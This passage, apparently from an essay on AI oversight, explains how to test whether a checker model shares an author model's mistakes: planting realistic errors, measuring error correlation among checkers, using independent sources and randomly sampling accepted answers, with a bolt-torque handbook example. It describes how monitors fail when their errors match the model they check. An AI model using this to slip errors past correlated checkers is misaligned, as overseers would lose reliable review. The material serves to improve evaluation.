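One method is to plant known mistakes. If testers change the torque from 90 newton metres to 900, any competent checker will notice, and the testers will learn nothing about the figure in the handbook. They should include mistakes made by the author whose work the checker will check, collected from its answers to questions whose answers someone has established independently. They should also give the checker other authors' wrong answers to the same questions. If the checker misses 30 of 100 mistakes by the first author and 12 of 100 by the others, it probably shares some of the first author's errors, although that author's mistakes may just be harder to spot.

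Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that several checkers share. About 100 examples are enough for a rough idea, but two checkers that each err on 8% of cases will make only about eight errors each, so the measured correlation could be far off. The average correlation can also mislead. In one experiment, they reversed labels on pairs where a subgroup of checkers had a common weakness. The correlation between the checkers' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the whole group look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable. Testers should also look at which cases fail and which checkers fail on them.

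Another method is to give the checker sources the author didn't have. For the bolt, these could be the manufacturer's drawings or repair records. If the checker then rejects instructions it had passed from memory, someone can find out which source is right. A model from another company that learned from the same websites is a weaker safeguard, and so is a web search that returns those websites.

The most direct method is to pick some cases at random and look at the things themselves. The sample has to include answers the checker accepted. Many organisations investigate only the cases where author and checker disagree, which cannot find a shared error. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, investigating every disagreement would find 3.6 of the author's 10 mistakes per 100 cases and miss the other 6.4.

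In that example, a random sample of 100 accepted answers would contain about seven mistakes, compared with about one if the errors were unrelated, so even a small sample can expose a serious problem. Whoever examines the sampled answers must also avoid the source that may have caused the mistakes. Looking up the bolt's torque in the handbook would only repeat the error, so someone has to tighten a few bolts to the stated torque and see whether they hold.
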